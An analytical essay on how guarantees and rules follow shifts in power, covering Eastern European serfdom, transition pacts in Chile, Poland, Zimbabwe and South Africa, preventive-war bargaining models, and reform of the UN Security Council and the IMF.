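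On this account, towns helped peasants both by taking in runaways and by making kings less dependent on nobles. It is hard to tell how much each mattered, or whether weak towns caused serfdom or resulted from it. Nobles strong enough to obtain serfdom may also have been strong enough to keep the towns poor.

A ruler who disliked serfdom could not always do much about it. The Swedish crown, which did not allow serfdom in Sweden itself, took over half the manors in the province of Estonia between 1641 and the 1680s. Raster reports that life did not improve for the serfs and that German nobles still ran many of the estates. Average dues more than tripled over the same decades.

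Village organisation could work against peasants, although Brenner expected it to help them resist better. Peters notes that Russia and Bohemia had fairly strong peasant communities before the Black Death, and that nobles often won over village leaders with privileges. In Bohemia, the remaining villagers had to take on a runaway's burdens, so villages reported runaways. When Bohemian serfs rose together in 1680, their lords put down the revolt with the state's help.

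The English rebels of 1381 also lost, so success in open revolt does not explain why the two countries differed. The treatment of peasants who left on their own mattered more. An English villein could often find another landowner to take him in, whereas the Bohemian state made landlords return runaways. Leaving requires much less cooperation than a revolt, so English peasants could gain from the labour shortage without acting together, as long as landowners did not unite to stop them.

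In the east, formal abolition came well before the end of forced labour. Emperor Joseph II abolished serfdom in Bohemia in 1781, but peasants there owed labour to their landlords until 1848. The Estonian nobility abolished serfdom in 1816 and 1819 but kept the labour dues for another three decades or more. The Estonian reform allowed former serfs to move within the country if they registered with the police. Raster traced these moves and found that the manors people moved to required, on average, 2.28 fewer days of labour a week per Haken than the ones they had left.

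## Guarantees negotiated by groups about to lose power

The Estonian nobles gave up serfdom while they were still strong enough to keep the land and the labour dues. Rulers who expect to lose an election or a war often try something similar, leaving office before they have to and asking for protection in return. In such a settlement, called a pact, a group gives up power in exchange for guarantees such as freedom from prosecution, secure property or a share of the seats in parliament.

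A pact is possible because a declining group can still do harm. A general who is losing support could fight for another two years, and the opposition may let him keep his liberty and his pension to avoid that fighting. Once he has handed over the army, however, he faces the same commitment problem as the citizens in the franchise model, and so would the parties to a settlement between humans and AI agents.

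Suppose that holding on is worth 3 a year to the general, and that a protected retirement is worth 5. He values next year at 0.9 of this one. In each later year there is a probability b that the new rulers break the guarantee, after which he gets nothing. His choices are worth:

- hold on: 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30
- retire: 5 / (1 − 0.9(1 − b))

Retirement is worth 50 to the ruler if the guarantee is certain, about 34 if b is 5 per cent and about 26 if b is 10 per cent. He refuses once b is above about 7 per cent, even though any protected year is better for him than a year of fighting. An old ruler who values next year at only 0.7 of this one would accept a risk of up to 29 per cent. A guarantee that is only likely to last for the ruler's lifetime may therefore be enough to get him to leave.

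### Why rulers negotiate

O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986), in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, drew on a project about Latin America and southern Europe that began while several of the dictatorships were still in place. They treat a regime as a coalition of hard-liners and soft-liners. They describe soft-liners as insiders who have realised that the regime will eventually need elections of some kind to be accepted as legitimate (quoted in Biekart, 2015). Adam Przeworski, also part of the project, argued in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* that a cohesive regime produces no compromise, which is why most dictatorships he knew of had fallen in war.

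Przeworski later set out a puzzle about these openings in SSRC's *Democratization Revisited*, a talk that the Social Science Research Council published:

1. A dictator either leaves things as they are or offers part of the opposition a limited role.
2. If he makes the offer, the opposition either accepts it, which produces a broader dictatorship, or mobilises for democracy.
3. If the opposition mobilises, he either represses it or gives way.

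The dictator most prefers a broader dictatorship, in which the opposition has a limited role, and least prefers democracy. The opposition most prefers democracy and least prefers the status quo. When both sides are well informed, democracy never results, whether or not the dictator can repress the opposition. If he can, the opposition expects him to and accepts the limited role. If he can't, he expects that opening the regime would lead to democracy, so he never offers to open it.

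One possible explanation is that rulers misjudge their position, which fits Treisman's count of mistakes. Before Poland's election of June 1989, a reformist communist assured Przeworski that the party would win more than half of the 100 Senate seats, but it won none. The other is that the dictator's prospects change, so that leaving with guarantees becomes better for him than risking overthrow. Przeworski lists an economic crisis, the death of a regime's founder, exhaustion in a civil war and foreign pressure as possible causes. None of these predicts collapse well. His statistical model, which included every economic, political and cultural variable he could find, predicted two of the 49 collapses of dictatorships between 1950 and 1990.

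O'Donnell and Schmitter are just as cautious. They describe transitions as times when people make crucial decisions in a hurry, with poor information, and may not be sure of their own interests. Przeworski warns in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that after such a bargain a country may get stuck with limits on political competition or the threat of military intervention.

### Constitutions that outlive dictatorships

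Some outgoing rulers try to solve the commitment problem by writing the new democracy's constitution themselves. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo (2018) counted 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66 per cent), the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. The share was 55 per cent (18 of 33) before 1950 and about 70 per cent afterwards.

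Some of these constitutions protect the old elite by giving the army a veto or seats in parliament, banning left-wing parties or forbidding retrospective punishment. Others draw electoral districts that favour the old elite's supporters. Many also require large majorities for any amendment, which makes the rest of the document harder to change. Albertus and Menaldo add that opponents of a constitution may not agree on what should replace it. The army can also treat a breach as a signal to act.

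Democracies later replaced 26 of the 80 inherited constitutions. Only 12 underwent major amendments that reduced the elite's advantages. The book gives two counts, 30 and 36, of the constitutions that democracies never amended, and eight of those democracies collapsed before changing anything.

The death of the former dictator was the best predictor of constitutional change that Albertus and Menaldo found. It raised the yearly rate at which democracies amended or replaced his constitution by 156 per cent, after allowing for the passage of time. The deaths of caretaker leaders, who had held office for less than a year to organise elections, made no clear difference. A slump in economic growth also made change more likely, but only if the dictator was already dead. These results cover both minor and major amendments and are somewhat weaker for major ones alone.

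The constitutions seem to have protected the dictators who left them. New democracies punished 19 of the 113 last dictators with exile, prison or death, and were about 25 per cent less likely to do so if they had inherited the dictatorship's constitution. Dictators who left a constitution also lived longer after losing office. Albertus and Menaldo report that they lived 5.1 per cent longer, but their coefficient of 0.512 on a logarithmic scale implies about two thirds longer. These differences may partly reflect the dictators' strength, because a ruler who can impose a constitution may be hard to punish anyway.

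The 80 cases also represent fewer than 80 pacts. They come from 49 countries, with five from Argentina. Albertus and Menaldo classify a constitution by who adopted it, whatever it contains, and they accept that a few, including Poland's and Romania's, did little to favour the old elite. They count second chambers and proportional representation as possible signs of elite bias, though many democracies chose these for themselves. South Africa and Zimbabwe are missing from the data, probably because the definition of democracy requires a transfer of power between parties. Case histories are therefore a better guide to why particular guarantees held.

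### Chile

General Pinochet's government wrote Chile's constitution in secret and won approval for it in a September 1980 plebiscite held under a state of emergency. The constitution provided for a second plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should stay for another eight years. He lost, with 55 per cent voting against him, but he still had more than a year in office to prepare for a civilian government.

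The constitution provided for nine appointed senators, four of them chosen by a security council on which the armed forces held at least half the seats. The president could not dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998. The army received a tenth of the state's copper revenue, and its budget could not fall in real terms. An amnesty covered political crimes committed from 1973 to 1978.

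Voters approved a set of amendments in July 1989. Albertus and Menaldo argue that the government mainly served itself with these changes, though most accounts treat them as a compromise with the opposition. For example, the government cut the next president's term from eight years to four and made the laws on the armed forces harder to change. The opposition gained the repeal of the ban on parties that preached class conflict. It also gained an increase in elected senators from 26 to 38, which reduced the appointed senators' share of the chamber from 26 to 19 per cent.

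In Chile's December 1989 election, the centre-left coalition won 22 of the Senate's 38 elected seats and the right won 16, but the nine appointed senators gave the right a majority.

The government had also used the results of the 1988 plebiscite to design an electoral system in which each district elected two members. A coalition took both seats only if it won more than twice as many votes as the next one. If one coalition won 60 per cent of the vote and another won 35 per cent, each therefore got one seat. In 2001 the right won 47.5 per cent of the seats in the lower house with 39.1 per cent of the votes.

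In 2005 Chile's Congress abolished the appointed Senate seats, effective the following year, and let the president dismiss military commanders. Pinochet had lost much of his influence by then. British police had arrested him in London in 1998 at Spain's request, and Chilean courts later removed his immunity, though he died in 2006 without a conviction. The right also had less reason to defend the appointed seats, because centre-left presidents had begun to fill some of them and the right expected to lose more ground if the system continued. The right kept the electoral system until Congress replaced it in 2015.

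Chile's Pinochet-era constitution has survived two attempts to replace it. After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters supported a new constitution in an October 2020 referendum. The right won fewer than a quarter of the seats in the elected convention, too few to block anything, but 62 per cent of voters rejected the convention's draft in September 2022. Right-wing parties dominated a second drafting body, and about 56 per cent of voters rejected its draft in December 2023. The old constitution, now much amended, remains in force because voters disliked both replacements, not because an old elite vetoed them.

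### Poland

In Poland the opposition overturned the main guarantee within months. The communist government and the trade union Solidarity held Round Table talks from February to April 1989 and agreed that the communists and their allies would have 299 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, regardless of the vote. The opposition could compete for the other 161 and for a new Senate. The two houses would together elect a president, whom both sides expected to be the communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski.

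Solidarity won all 161 seats open to it in June and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. It still kept its side of the bargain over the presidency. Jaruzelski won in July with one vote more than he needed, because some Solidarity members stayed away or spoiled their ballots.

Only 173 of the 299 reserved seats belonged to the communists themselves. Another 103 belonged to two small parties that had obeyed them for forty years. In August these parties changed sides, which gave Solidarity and its new partners 264 seats, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc. No one had broken a rule, because the agreement had guaranteed seats but could not guarantee how their holders would vote once the communists could no longer reward or punish them.

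Mazowiecki left the defence and interior ministries to communists until the summer of 1990, when Soviet troops were still in the country but Moscow had made clear it would not intervene. Jaruzelski stepped down early, and Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, won a direct presidential election that December. The first fully free election to the Sejm followed in October 1991. Two years later the communists' successor party came first in an election and returned to government, having benefited much more from the right to compete than from the reserved seats.

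### Zimbabwe and South Africa

Zimbabwe's guarantees were temporary. At Lancaster House in London, between September and December 1979, Britain brokered an end to the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where a white minority of about 3 per cent of the population had fought to keep control. The constitution gave white voters 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly, and for seven years only a unanimous vote of the House could remove those seats.

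A separate clause protected property for ten years under the same rule. The state could force the sale of farmland for resettlement only if the owner was underusing it, and had to pay promptly in money the owner could take abroad. The guerrilla leaders almost left the talks over this clause. They stayed after Britain and the United States offered to help pay for land, and after neighbouring governments that sheltered their fighters pressed them to settle.

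Both guarantees lasted their full terms. Parliament abolished the white seats in 1987, and in 1990 it amended the property clause so that the state could take any farmland and pay within a reasonable time. But large seizures did not begin for another ten years. About 6,000 white farmers had owned some 40 per cent of the country at independence, and Robert Mugabe's government needed the exports and jobs they provided.

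In February 2000 Mugabe lost a referendum on a new constitution and faced a strong opposition party that many white farmers supported. War veterans began to occupy farms with the government's backing. Over the next few years the state took most of the roughly 4,500 remaining commercial farms, and in 2005 a constitutional amendment barred owners from contesting the seizures in court. The government now had more to gain from taking the farms, even though they were still valuable to the economy.

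South Africa's white minority negotiated from a stronger position. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading communist in the African National Congress (ANC), argued that the ANC had not defeated the government. The government still controlled the army, the police and the civil service, and any of them could wreck a new administration. Slovo proposed "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire after a fixed period.

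The interim constitution of 1993 followed much of this plan. For up to five years, any party with at least 5 per cent of the seats could claim a share of the cabinet. Albertus and Menaldo emphasise that the settlement protected soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white, from replacement. They conclude that the outgoing National Party practically had a veto over the design of the country's institutions. This conclusion seems too strong, since the party had wanted permanent power sharing and did not get it. In cabinet it could ask for consensus, but the ANC could outvote it.

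The National Party left the cabinet in June 1996, three years early, after the final constitution made no provision for power sharing beyond 1999. It voted to disband in 2005, when several of its leaders had already joined the ANC.

The property clause is still in force, although the party that negotiated it no longer exists. The final constitution allows the state to expropriate land in the public interest, which explicitly includes land reform, but requires "just and equitable" compensation. Market value is only one of the factors that determine compensation, so the clause protects landowners less than Zimbabwe's did. However, it has no expiry date, and changing it requires the support of two thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

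In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the clause to allow expropriation without compensation. The amendment needed 267 votes in the Assembly and got 204, with 145 against. The Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical left-wing party, could have supplied the missing votes but wanted the state to take custody of all land. In January 2025 the president signed an ordinary law that allows nil compensation in some cases, on the view that this can be just and equitable under the existing clause.

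### What kept the guarantees in place

| Guarantee | What backed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Chile: appointed senators | The army, a large right-wing vote, high amendment thresholds | 1990–2006 |
| Chile: electoral system | Right-wing votes in Congress | 1989–2015 |
| Poland: 299 seats in the Sejm | Communist control of the state, Soviet power | Majority lost in August 1989, seats gone in 1991 |
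| Zimbabwe: 20 white seats | A unanimity rule with a seven-year limit | 1980–87 |
| Zimbabwe: land clause | A unanimity rule with a ten-year limit, farm exports, foreign money | 1980–90, with mass seizures from 2000 |
| South Africa: cabinet posts | The new government's need for the old army and civil service | 1994–96, when the National Party left |
| South Africa: property clause | Private capital, the courts, a two-thirds rule | Since 1994, with a new version from 1997 |

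The longest-lasting guarantees belonged to groups that kept something the new rulers could not easily take or replace, as Chile's officers kept the army. Linz and Stepan point out in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* that officers see themselves as a permanent part of the state, whoever governs. Soldiers can therefore give up the presidency and keep their weapons, whereas Poland's communists had little left once they lost the state.

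Wealth protects its owners best when they can move it. A South African investor can sell his shares and send the money abroad, so a government that threatens property risks losing the capital before it can seize it. A Zimbabwean farmer could not take his land with him. His skills and knowledge of export markets were hard to replace, which probably helped protect him in the 1990s, but they did not save him from a government willing to accept a collapse in farm output.

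High amendment thresholds worked best when the protected group or its allies held enough seats to block amendments. Chile's right had such a minority until 2005 and wanted to keep it. Zimbabwe's unanimity rule was far stricter, but it expired on a fixed date, so the government knew exactly how long it had to wait. Opponents of a guarantee with no expiry date, such as South Africa's property clause, need a large majority each time they try to change it.

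Outside guarantors were the least reliable support. Foreign governments seem to have been better at getting the parties to sign agreements than at enforcing them. Britain contributed about £44 million to land reform in Zimbabwe, but in 1997 its new government denied any special responsibility for the cost of buying land. In 2008 a tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled in favour of a group of dispossessed farmers. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and in 2010 the Community's leaders suspended the tribunal. Poland's communists also lost whatever protection the Soviet Union had given them when it retreated.

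Lassalle would have said that when a guarantee lasted, it merely recorded power the group had never lost. Poland fits his view, because the reserved majority disappeared as soon as the party lost control of its allies. So does Zimbabwe in the 1990s, when farmers kept their land for a decade after the clause had lost most of its force. South Africa fits in part. The ANC held more than two thirds of the Assembly between 2004 and 2009 but left the property clause alone, so something other than the amendment rule must have restrained it, perhaps fear of scaring off investors.

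Other evidence is harder to explain this way. In Chile in 1989, the right lost the Senate election but still controlled the chamber, because the constitution gave it votes it had not won. The army's weapons may explain why the centre-left tolerated this at first, but the electoral system lasted a decade after Congress brought the commanders under civilian authority. In South Africa in 2021, an amendment to the property clause would have passed if the constitution had required only an ordinary majority. Both cases roughly fit Albertus and Menaldo's argument that an elite's de facto power fades after it leaves office, and that it uses the constitution to replace some of what it is losing.

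In Chile and South Africa, the rules changed who won particular votes, so they did more than reflect the balance of power. But the protected groups in those countries still had soldiers, money or a large block of voters, and none of the four well-known cases shows a guarantee lasting for decades after all of those had gone. We also can't measure from these four cases how much of the protection came from the rules.

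### The price of a peaceful exit

The main objection to pacts is that they reward the people who did the damage. Pinochet's officials mostly escaped punishment. Albertus and Menaldo followed 13 of the most senior and found that the harshest penalty was a four-year sentence for corruption. Several joined company boards, and others became senators. The victims of a dictatorship seldom take part in the talks, and later generations inherit rules they didn't help make.

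Pacts may also preserve inequality. Albertus and Menaldo blame the settlement of the 1990s for Black South Africans earning, on average, a sixth of what white South Africans earn. They found that democracies that kept a dictatorship's constitution unamended are less equal than other democracies, and that those that amended it are more equal. They report that income inequality in Chile was higher ten years after Pinochet stepped down than when he left. This looks like captured democracy, though it relies more on the constitution than Acemoglu and Robinson's model requires.

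The pact probably isn't the whole explanation in South Africa. The ANC has governed since 1994 and made many economic choices of its own. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, notes that Cyril Ramaphosa, one of the constitution's main architects, became one of the country's richer men before he became president. It also doubts that Albertus and Menaldo's idea of an elite-biased democracy fits South Africa precisely. Some people who benefit from the present rules belong to a new elite that needed no guarantee from the old one.

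Przeworski answered the charge of betrayal in the SSRC talk. He recalled that most members of the project on transitions were socialists and found it painful to accept compromises on economic questions. But the dictatorships were killing people, systematically in Chile and at random in Argentina, and for the project's scholars democracy meant first of all "stopping the killing". He thought the accusation was easy to make after the dictatorships had fallen.

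The strength of this answer depends on what would have happened without a pact. The answer is strongest for Zimbabwe, where the war had killed more than 20,000 people, and for South Africa, where political violence killed about 14,000 between 1990 and 1994 while the parties were still negotiating. It is weaker for Chile in 1989. The opposition there had just won a plebiscite peacefully and had no army, so the likely alternative to a pact was a longer dictatorship or another coup.

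A pact that prevents a war can still be temporary. Linz and Stepan distinguish brief undemocratic limits around the first election from power-sharing arrangements that last long enough to shut new groups out of politics. A time limit reduces the injustice, but it also makes the guarantee less valuable to the people giving up power. Zimbabwe's white farmers were formally protected for ten years, though the protection lasted about twenty in practice. The South African government, which had been watching Zimbabwe, later held out for a property clause with no end date.

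## Rising states and the revision of international rules

Zimbabwe could ignore the regional tribunal because no police force could enforce its rulings. Most agreements between states have this weakness. Governments can sign a treaty and set up a court to interpret it, but when one of them disobeys a judgment, the others have to decide whether to respond. Political scientists call this lack of an authority above states "anarchy", though states often live in peace under it.

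International politics is a good test of the claim that rules follow power. Inside a country, courts and police can enforce a rule for years after the group that wanted it has weakened. States have no authority above them to do this, a condition called anarchy, so international rules depend on the support of the states themselves and should follow power if any rules do.

Powell (2006) shows that states can end up in wars that both would rather avoid because nobody can enforce an agreement between them. Suppose two states want a territory that they cannot divide, and one has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war. Both would do better to draw lots with the same odds, because they would avoid the losses of war. But the loser of the draw would still have its army, and nobody could make it accept the result.

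### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). In his account, a dominant state builds an international order that suits itself and its allies. Other states then grow at different speeds, largely because they industrialise at different times. War is most likely when a challenger dissatisfied with the order comes close to the dominant state in power. Later researchers held that this danger begins when the challenger reaches 80 per cent of the dominant state's power. The theory contradicts the older belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Organski thought a wide gap was safer, since the weaker side would not dare to attack and the stronger side would not need to.

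Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) starts from the settlement after a great war and focuses less on the moment of overtaking. In that settlement, the winner decides how territory is divided, how states rank and what rules they should follow. Power then moves to other states while these arrangements stay much the same. In the chapter *Hegemonic War and International Change*, Gilpin assumes that if states do not resolve this mismatch, the system will change until it fits the new distribution of power. The cycle of institutions and resources has a similar lag. In a later essay, he calls a system stable if changes can occur in it without threatening the dominant states' vital interests.

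Neither theory settles which side starts the war. Jack Levy raises this problem in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of a book by Steve Chan that criticises power transition theory. Organski wrote in 1958 that the challenger attacks before it has caught up, but in 1980 he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacks afterwards. Levy points out that a challenger which attacks early will probably lose, so it has good reason to wait, and its rival has good reason to attack first. He also thinks the theory lacks an account of bargaining. If the challenger will eventually get its way, the two states could agree on new rules and avoid war.

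### The preventive war calculation

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. One of his answers is that states face a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more from its rival once it is stronger.

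Suppose two states have a pie of size 1 to divide today and another tomorrow. If they fight, the war destroys a tenth of whatever remains and the winner takes the rest, including tomorrow's pie if they fight today. The declining state's chance of winning is 0.9 today but will fall to 0.1 tomorrow as its rival grows stronger.

1. War today is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 to the declining state.
2. By fighting tomorrow, the rival could expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, so it will not accept less than that.
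3. The most that peace can offer the declining state is therefore all of today's pie and 0.19 of tomorrow's, or 1.19.

The declining state attacks, even though both states would be better off if the rival took only 0.3 tomorrow. The declining state would then get 1.7 in total, and the rival would get more than the 0.18 it can expect from a war today. The rival would willingly promise this, but the declining state knows that the rival will be able to demand 0.81 tomorrow.

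| Rival's chance of winning tomorrow | What the rival can get by fighting tomorrow | Most that peace can offer the declining state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.73 | A bargain exists |
| 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.62 | About even |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.19 | War |

Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that bargaining fails if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what there is to divide minus what the two sides together could get by fighting now. In the example it is 0.2, the value that a war today would destroy. A rise to 0.9 increases what the rival can secure by 0.63, from 0.18 to 0.81, which is far more than the surplus. A rise to 0.3 adds only 0.09, which is less than the surplus.

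The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In a three-period version of the example, war today is worth 2.43 to the declining state, and the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the whole rise comes in the second period, the declining state can get at most 2.1 from peace, so it attacks. If the chance is 0.3 in the second period and 0.5 in the third, it can get up to 2.46 from peace, which is just enough to prevent an attack, because the slower rise gives it more time to benefit from its strength.

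Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept, not a future attack by its rival. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on to control Saudi Arabia's oil as well as Kuwait's, it could have driven a much harder bargain. The argument holds even if each government knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

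Powell sees the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's work on the franchise. Citizens who can revolt today are in the position of the declining state, and rulers can reassure them by giving them the vote. States have fewer ways to give away future power, but Fearon points to the old practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that governments also create demilitarised zones and abandon weapons programmes so that their neighbours have less to fear. A rising state that can reliably limit its future power in such ways removes the reason for attacking it.

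Ordinary economic growth is usually too slow to cause a preventive war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, consider large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. A country that grows three percentage points faster than its rival needs about 23 years to double its relative size, which gives the two governments time to make many small adjustments. Military power can change faster. Germany's plan for a two-front war assumed that Russia would take six weeks to mobilise, but new railways, partly funded by French investors, were cutting this to two. Russia was also expanding its army, and contemporaries forecast that it would have three soldiers for every German one by 1917. Many German leaders wanted to fight before then, which is the best-known reason for seeing the First World War as preventive.

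### The evidence on power transitions

Organski and Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output to measure power. They found no war among the leading contenders between 1860 and 1975 unless one had been overtaking another, and about half of the overtakings led to war. Those wars were the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They also found that defeated countries tended to return to their old growth path within about two decades. In the calculation above, the winner keeps everything for good, so this finding makes preventive war less attractive than it is in the model.

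Four wars are a small sample, and Levy accepts only some of them. Neither Prussia nor Japan was trying to replace Britain, the dominant state of the period. Germany's naval race with Britain was largely over by 1912, and in 1914 its leaders worried more about Russia. Chan lists other great-power wars that happened without a transition. He concludes that a transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, although Levy adds that it could still make war much more likely.

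Dissatisfaction is a bigger difficulty because most tests leave it out, even though in the theory satisfied states do not fight. Researchers can't agree on how to measure it. Some have compared countries' alliances, and others have looked at what governments pay to borrow. If researchers decide that a challenger was dissatisfied only after it has gone to war, the theory can't be proven wrong. Patrick Rhamey defends the theory in the same roundtable. In his view, its core claim is probabilistic, that war is more likely between states of similar power, and studies of regional rivals and smaller states support this. He also cites research finding that dominant states seldom strike first, which counts against the preventive war argument unless most shifts in power are too slow to trigger such a war.

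The political scientist Graham Allison popularized the subject as Thucydides's Trap. Thucydides had blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

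The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* claims that selection bias does not arise, because the project tried to include every case. But which cases count depends on how one defines rising and ruling powers, and a replication project at New York University points out that Allison's team never formally defined either. The team took its cases from standard histories, which probably cover rivalries that ended in war more fully. Some of its choices are debatable. It classes the Habsburgs as the rising power against France from 1519 and as the ruling power against the Ottomans in much the same decades. The Dutch Republic, which it classes as a ruling power, was still dominant after its wars with England. Levy adds that Allison mixes contests over a single region with contests over world leadership.

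Even if every case on Allison's list were sound, war in twelve of the sixteen would be weak evidence that a shift in power makes war more likely. We would also need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other, and the list leaves those periods out.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that power transitions are rare, usually peaceful and more often the result of wars than their cause. In one of Allison's cases, for example, Prussia's population rose from about a third of France's in 1820 to almost four fifths by 1870, and much of the increase came from land Prussia annexed after its victories in the 1860s. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses data on wars since 1648 to argue that rising and dominant powers have fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain. A model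 in which states care only about their share of a pie leaves this motive out.

The oldest peaceful case is unusual because the pope was something close to an authority above the states. After Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal both claimed the new lands. The pope drew a line between their zones, Portugal rejected it, and in 1494 the two agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to move the line west. The Case File argues that the pope could help prevent a war because he could excommunicate either king, damaging his legitimacy. Neither country could easily afford another war, so it is hard to say how much the threat of excommunication contributed to the peace.

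### How Britain made way for the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s. In 1895 the United States demanded a say in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. In January 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that a war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility".

Britain gave way instead. Its navy was supposed to match the next two largest combined, but the Admiralty quietly stopped counting the American fleet. In 1904 the head of the navy advised that Britain could not escape a humiliating defeat in a war with the United States, and that preparing for one was therefore a waste of time. Britain also gave up its legal right to keep the United States from controlling a canal across Central America alone. An 1850 treaty had barred either country from taking sole control of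 one, but in 1901 Britain signed a new treaty that let the United States build and run the canal by itself. By the end of 1903, Britain had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska and received nothing in return.

About forty years after the American Civil War, Salisbury wrote that Britain could have cut the United States down to a manageable size by intervening in it, but that "two such chances are not given to a nation". He was applying the logic of preventive war in hindsight. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that dominant powers often miss such chances because it is hard to tell early on which state will become a challenger, and because a rising state may be careful not to provoke them.

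Power transition theorists explain the peace by saying that the United States was satisfied with the British order and only wanted a larger share of its benefits. Levy considers this plausible. But Britain also had a more dangerous rival nearby in Germany, and no ally in the western hemisphere to help it fight. By 1900 it was too late for a preventive war, since Britain could no longer expect to win. The terms of peace were also tolerable, because Britain lost influence in the Caribbean but kept its empire and its trade. The case fits both the preventive war model and power transition theory, so it can't be used to choose between them. It does show that a stronger state can get a treaty rewritten without going to war over it.

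### Seats on the Security Council

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave permanent seats on the Security Council to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Each can veto any substantive resolution. An amendment to the Charter takes effect only if two thirds of the member states ratify it, including all five permanent members.

States have enlarged the UN Security Council once. By 1963 decolonisation had more than doubled the number of UN members, and the new states used their majority in the General Assembly to pass an amendment adding four elected seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, but all five permanent members had ratified it by 1965. They gave up little power, because the new seats came without a veto.

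In 1971 the UN General Assembly transferred China's permanent seat on the Security Council to the communist government in Beijing without amending the UN Charter. Beijing had controlled the mainland for over twenty years, but the Nationalist government had kept the seat after losing the civil war and retreating to Taiwan. The Charter assigns the seat to the Republic of China without specifying a government, so the Assembly could change who occupied it by deciding which government represented China.

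The list of permanent members of the UN Security Council has stayed the same, although Germany, Japan and India have larger economies than France. Those three and Brazil proposed six new permanent seats in 2005, but it never came to a vote. Italy, Pakistan and other regional rivals opposed the proposal, and African governments wanted vetoes for the new members. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, UN members promised to reform the Council and treat Africa's case as a priority, without saying which states would get seats or when.

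This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every shift of power changes the rules. The claim about backing fits better, since the five states that would have to ratify a change can all accept the present list, and the states that want a change cannot agree on one. They face the same kind of collective action problem as the English landowners after the Black Death. The rule may also have weakened in practice. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, and they seem to have kept the right partly because they don't use it.

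### Votes at the IMF and the Asian bank

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota, which determines how much money it contributes and most of its voting power. Changing quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block any change on its own.

IMF members are supposed to review their quotas at least every five years. In 2010 they agreed to move more than 6 per cent of the total to emerging and developing countries, which would raise China's share from 4 to 6.4 per cent. The US administration supported the deal, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The latest completed review, the sixteenth, ended in December 2023 with an agreement to increase every quota by half, which would leave each country's share unchanged. Too few members had consented by the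 first deadline, in November 2024, for the increase to take effect. The IMF's governors also asked its executive board to develop, by June 2025, possible approaches to redistributing quotas for use in the next review.

China produces about a sixth of the world's output but has about 6 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, slightly fewer than Japan. The United States also has a smaller share of votes than of output, but enough for a veto. Several European countries have more votes than the size of their economies would justify. Voting shares have moved toward the distribution of economic power, but slowly and only partly.

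A rising state that can't get more votes in an old institution can start a new one. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain applied in March 2015 and other European governments soon followed. That month the American treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, warned Congress that its delay in approving new IMF quotas was making even allies doubt America's commitment. Congress approved the quotas nine months later. China's new alternative may have helped persuade it, although the timing alone does not prove this.

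The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in 2016 and had about 110 approved members by 2025, without the United States or Japan. China holds about 26 per cent of the votes, and major decisions need 75 per cent, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF. In other ways the bank has behaved much like its older rivals. It has co-financed many projects with the World Bank, and its largest borrower is India, which is not an ally of China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the bank suspended its business with Russia, one of its largest shareholders. It raises money on international bond markets and needs a good credit rating, which limits how far it can depart from investors' expectations.

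### Orders that are easier to join than to overturn

The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *The Rise of China and the Future of the West* (2008) that the order led by the United States is "hard to overturn and easy to join". A country can grow rich by trading within it, without conquering anyone. Many other rich countries also benefit from the order, so a challenger has to take on all of them, not just the United States. Nuclear weapons have also made a major war too destructive to be a way of replacing one order with another.

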